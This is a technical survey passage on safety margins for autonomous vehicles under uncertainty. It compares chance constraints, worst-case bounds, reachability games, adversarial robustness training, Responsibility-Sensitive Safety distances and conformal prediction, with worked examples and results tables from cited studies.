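In *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty*, Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues (2025) divide a total risk of 5 per cent equally among all the constraints and 50 time steps. With three cars, avoiding collisions alone requires 150 constraints, which raises $z$ from 1.64 to at least 3.40. They prove that their algorithm converges to an equilibrium that meets the chance constraints, but the proof relies on a technical assumption that they can so far justify only with a condition they consider too strong. The guarantee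 also doesn't cover stopping the algorithm after a finite number of rounds.

In 100 simulated crossings, three cars following this equilibrium took 4.8 seconds and collided twice. A planner that controlled only one car and treated the others as moving obstacles took 9.6 seconds and had no collisions. Part of the time saved comes from coordination, because one calculation set the strategies of all three cars. Ren and colleagues also ran small robots 50 times without a collision, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 per cent.

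Their noise disturbs only the motion, and the strategies respond to the exact state, so $\varepsilon^s$ is zero. *Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints* (2025) instead replaces the chance constraints with stricter constraints on expected values.

### Planning for the worst error

A designer who doesn't trust any probability distribution can assume a limit on each error instead. If the gap estimate is never off by more than $E_s$ and the acceleration never by more than $E_a$, a plan that looks $T$ seconds ahead is safe if

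$$\hat d \ge d_{\min} + E_s + \tfrac{1}{2}E_a T^2$$

The guarantee holds for any pattern of errors within the limits, however long they last, but the margin has to cover the sum of the largest errors. With limits of three standard deviations (1.5 metres for position and 0.6 m/s² for acceleration), the margin three seconds ahead is 1.5 + 2.7 = 4.2 metres. This is about a metre more than the chance constraint needs for a lasting acceleration error.

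Other drivers' movements add much more to the margin. A car travelling at 30 m/s that can accelerate at 4 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere along a 54-metre stretch of road three seconds later. A planner that keeps clear of the whole stretch will rarely find room to merge.

A reachability game reduces this caution by accounting for the planner's ability to react. Its solution is the set of states from which an opponent can force a collision whatever the car does. Zhang and Fisac apply this to a road user hidden from view, using two sets. The danger zone contains the states from which the hidden road user could still force a collision after coming into view. The forward hidden set contains the states it could have reached while out of the car's view. The car can guarantee its safety exactly when it has a plan along which these two sets never overlap. The planner checks this before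 each step, and if the check fails, it switches to an evasive manoeuvre that the previous check showed to be available.

Zhang and Fisac compared their planner with a more cautious one that avoids every place a hidden vehicle could reach. At a simulated junction where parked trucks blocked the view, the cautious planner always froze before the junction, while theirs approached slowly until it could see enough to cross or stop. On a two-way road, their planner dropped back from a slow truck to see past it, then moved out while keeping room to return to its lane. The cautious planner stayed behind the truck. These are demonstrations in a few scenarios, so they don't provide a collision rate.

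The guarantee also depends on accurate perception and strong braking. The simulator supplied the exact states of all visible road users, and the car could brake at 8 m/s², more than the 6.9 m/s² typical of dry asphalt. Ignoring reaction time, a car with 50 metres of visibility over a hill can stop within that distance from up to 28 m/s at that braking rate, but only from up to 20 m/s on the wet road in the earlier table. To allow for perception error, a designer could enlarge the danger zone by the largest possible error in position and speed.

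### Training against an adversary

Calculating the worst error is often too hard, so some researchers train a second system to search for harmful ones. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train a driver and an adversary together. The adversary changes what the driver observes:

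$$o' = o + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le E$$

Here $o$ is the correct observation and $\delta$ corresponds to $\varepsilon^s$. The second condition limits the change in each entry of the observation to at most $E$. The adversary earns a reward only for collisions, and it can plan a series of small errors that gradually lead the car into danger. Training also keeps the driver's actions similar for $o$ and $o'$, and limits the estimated collision risk when the observation is correct.

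The table shows success rates in a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic.

| Largest change $E$ | Ordinary training (SAC) | Earlier adversarial training (DARRL) | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

At $E = 0.05$, the improvement over the earlier method is 19 percentage points, or 27.9 per cent in relative terms. Without attacks, the car drove slightly slower than it did after ordinary training, averaging 12.6 m/s instead of 13.1 m/s.

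The success rate is higher at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is unexpected because an adversary allowed to make the larger changes could also make the smaller ones. Either the adversary missed the most harmful errors at 0.05, or the driving policies in the two tests differed. Either way, the 87.2 per cent is not a worst-case guarantee. The same limit $E$ applies to distances, directions and speeds, so it doesn't translate directly into metres of sensor error. The adversary also doesn't add errors to execution.

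### Safe distances by rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model proposed by the driving-technology company Mobileye, sets a minimum distance from the physics of an emergency stop. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the standard formula for a car following another:

$$d_{\text{RSS}} = v\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}t_r^2 + \frac{(v+a_{\max}t_r)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

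The rear car travels at speed $v$, may accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$ during its response time $t_r$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. (The paper's text assigns $a_{\max}$ to the front car, but it belongs to the rear car.) A negative result counts as zero.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. The car must then make a "proper response", such as braking until the distance is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that this response prevents collisions between cars travelling in the same direction. The proof applies only if the formula's inputs are correct.

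Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $t_r = 0.5$ seconds, $a_{\max} = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The required distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. Perception error affects the measured gap and both speeds. If the rear car overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated distance is 2.6 metres too short. To allow for errors of three standard deviations in the earlier car-following example, the planner can subtract 1.5 metres from the measured gap and 0.9 m/s from the front car's speed. Together, these allowances add 3.7 metres to the measured gap the planner needs.

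Weak brakes have a larger effect. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance rises by 18.4 metres, to 58.8 metres.

On ice, the difference between the two cars' grip matters most. If neither can accelerate or brake at more than 1 m/s², the formula requires only 20 metres, because the front car also takes a long time to stop. If the front car has better tyres and can brake at 1.5 m/s², the required distance rises to 87 metres.

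*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that using a single worst-case distance for both dry roads and icy hills would produce a car few people want to use. It proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own proof of safety. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right region. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) similarly separates the current distance, which radar can measure reliably, from the required distance, which depends on uncertain estimates such as friction.

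Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, adjust the formula to the road ahead. A vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, classifies the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting every two seconds. The planner uses the surface to set the friction coefficient $\mu$ and limits its assumed braking to $\mu g$. It also adds a margin for poor visibility:

$$\Delta = (d_0 + \tau v)(1-o_f)^k, \qquad 0 < k \le 1$$

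Here $o_f$ is 1 when visibility is perfect and 0 when it is worst, while $d_0$ and $\tau$ set the size of the margin. When $k$ is below 1, the formula adds a lot of margin for a moderate loss of visibility, although Yang and colleagues write that it adds little. For example, with $k = 0.5$, losing a quarter of the visibility adds half of the full margin.

In 54 simulated runs where the lead car braked hard, the adaptive planner always stopped safely. The same planner with fixed settings for a dry road and clear weather succeeded in 81.5 per cent of runs overall and 50 per cent on snow. Its following distance was usually long enough, but it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and left the lane. This is good evidence for adapting to friction, but the conditions were favourable because Yang and colleagues matched the friction values to the simulator and trained the model on images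 from it. Training raised the share of test images for which the model got all four labels right from 42.5 to 98.3 per cent.

### When rare errors are larger than assumed

A margin of 2.03 metres keeps the risk per step at 0.0025 per cent only if the extreme errors also follow the normal distribution. Suppose 99 per cent of errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, but the other 1 per cent, perhaps caused by glare or misdetection, have a standard deviation of 2.5 metres. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.50 to 0.56 metres, which an engineer could easily overlook, but the risk per step rises to 0.21 per cent, more than 80 times the intended value.

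Relying on the standard deviation alone, without assuming a normal distribution, isn't practical. Cantelli's inequality, the tightest general bound for this case, requires $z = 31.6$ for a risk of 0.1 per cent, which means a margin of 15.8 metres.

Worst-case planning avoids assumptions about probability but needs a limit that the errors never exceed. Engineers can often find one for braking errors on a known surface. Perception errors are harder to bound because the software can miss a vehicle completely. Zhang and Fisac treat every unseen area as possibly occupied, which accounts for vehicles hidden by obstacles but not for those the software misses in plain view.

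### How much room a merge allows

Every extra metre of margin also reduces the number of gaps a car can use. Suppose a car 5 metres long is merging at 20 m/s and needs at least 5 metres in front and behind. The gaps in the other lane average 20 metres and follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare. The table uses the margins calculated above, with an acceleration error that lasts three seconds.

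| Allowance on each side | Gap needed | Usable gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m, no margin for error | 15 m | 47% |
| 5 m + 3.18 m (chance constraint) | 21.4 m | 34% |
| 5 m + 4.2 m (worst case) | 23.4 m | 31% |
| 40.4 m (RSS) | 85.8 m | 1.4% |

The margins for noise rule out roughly a third of the otherwise usable gaps. RSS rules out nearly all of them, mostly because it assumes that the car in front may brake twice as hard as the one behind.

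These figures are for fixed gaps. In a game, another driver may slow down to make room, which is one reason the cars in Ren and colleagues' simulation crossed in half the time. That time saving disappears if the other driver doesn't cooperate, and a car that has started to merge expecting cooperation may then have no plan that satisfies its constraints.

### Margins that adapt to recorded errors

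Conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. An engineer records $K$ errors, sorts them from smallest to largest and uses the one at position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the margin, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the next error exceeds it. With 999 recordings and a risk of 0.1 per cent, the margin is the largest recorded error. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding the margin.

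Splitting the risk across steps requires a lot of data. A risk of 0.0025 per cent at each of 40 steps would require at least 39,999 recordings. Engineers can avoid the split by recording only the largest error in each encounter.

This also works for execution errors. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) compares the paths a vehicle model predicts with those the vehicle follows, and turns the difference into a margin. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calculates a lower limit on the actual clearance of a chosen path. It counts a whole drive as one observation because errors within a drive are related. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) points out that margins of equal size in both directions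 can be needlessly cautious, such as when a car is following another and only overestimating the gap is dangerous.

The guarantee can fail when other drivers react to the margin. If car A starts keeping more distance, car B drives differently, and A's old recordings no longer describe its errors in predicting B. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, therefore run the planner, record its prediction errors, move the margin most of the way towards the value recalculated from those errors, and repeat until the margin settles. It will settle if changing the margin by a metre always changes the resulting errors by less than a metre.

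They tested this with two simulated vehicles crossing each other's paths, using 200 runs for each method.

| Margin | Collisions | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 57.0% | 6.1 s |
| Calculated once | 0% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| Recalculated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.7 s |
| Recalculated, with retrained predictions | 1.5% | 97.0% | 6.8 s |

When Binny and Dixit calculated the margin only once, it was too wide and caused deadlocks. Recalculating it resolved most of them but led to one to three collisions in 200 runs. When three vehicles all used margins, the margin calculated once was too small, and errors exceeded it 40 per cent of the time, against a target of 10 per cent. Recalculating it with retrained predictions reduced this to 7 per cent and eliminated collisions. Without retraining, the margin seemed to settle but began to change again as the recalculation continued,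 so apparent convergence does not prove that a margin is stable.

The probability guarantee applies to the margin once it has settled, which leaves the earlier rounds unprotected. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a margin wide enough to be safe and narrow it gradually. If $r_j$ is the current margin and $q_j$ the one that the latest recordings support, the next margin is

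$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} \qquad \text{if } q_j \le r_j$$

The number $\kappa$ limits how much the other road users' movements can change per metre of change in the margin. With $r_j = 2$ metres, $q_j = 0.8$ metres and $\kappa = 0.25$, the new margin is 1.04 metres. The 0.24 metres added to $q_j$ covers the largest reaction to narrowing the margin by 0.96 metres.

In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian's path stayed within the predicted range at the intended rate of 90 per cent. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalculated the margin without the allowance for reactions, this rate fell almost to zero in the early rounds. In a second test, with drones, the margin fell from 8 metres to about 1, but all the methods avoided collisions because the other drones were already good at keeping clear.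 That test used $\kappa = 0.6$, but the proof that the margin converges requires $\kappa$ to be below one third.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends repeated updating to teams of different kinds of robots and lets the user choose how many robots may exceed their margins during a mission.

A 90 per cent guarantee is far too weak for a car that meets hundreds of other road users a day. To limit the risk to 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use would require about 1.5 million recorded encounters before each update. A sharper formula of the kind Binny and Dixit use would require about 3,000, and the car would have to record new ones whenever it changed how it drives.
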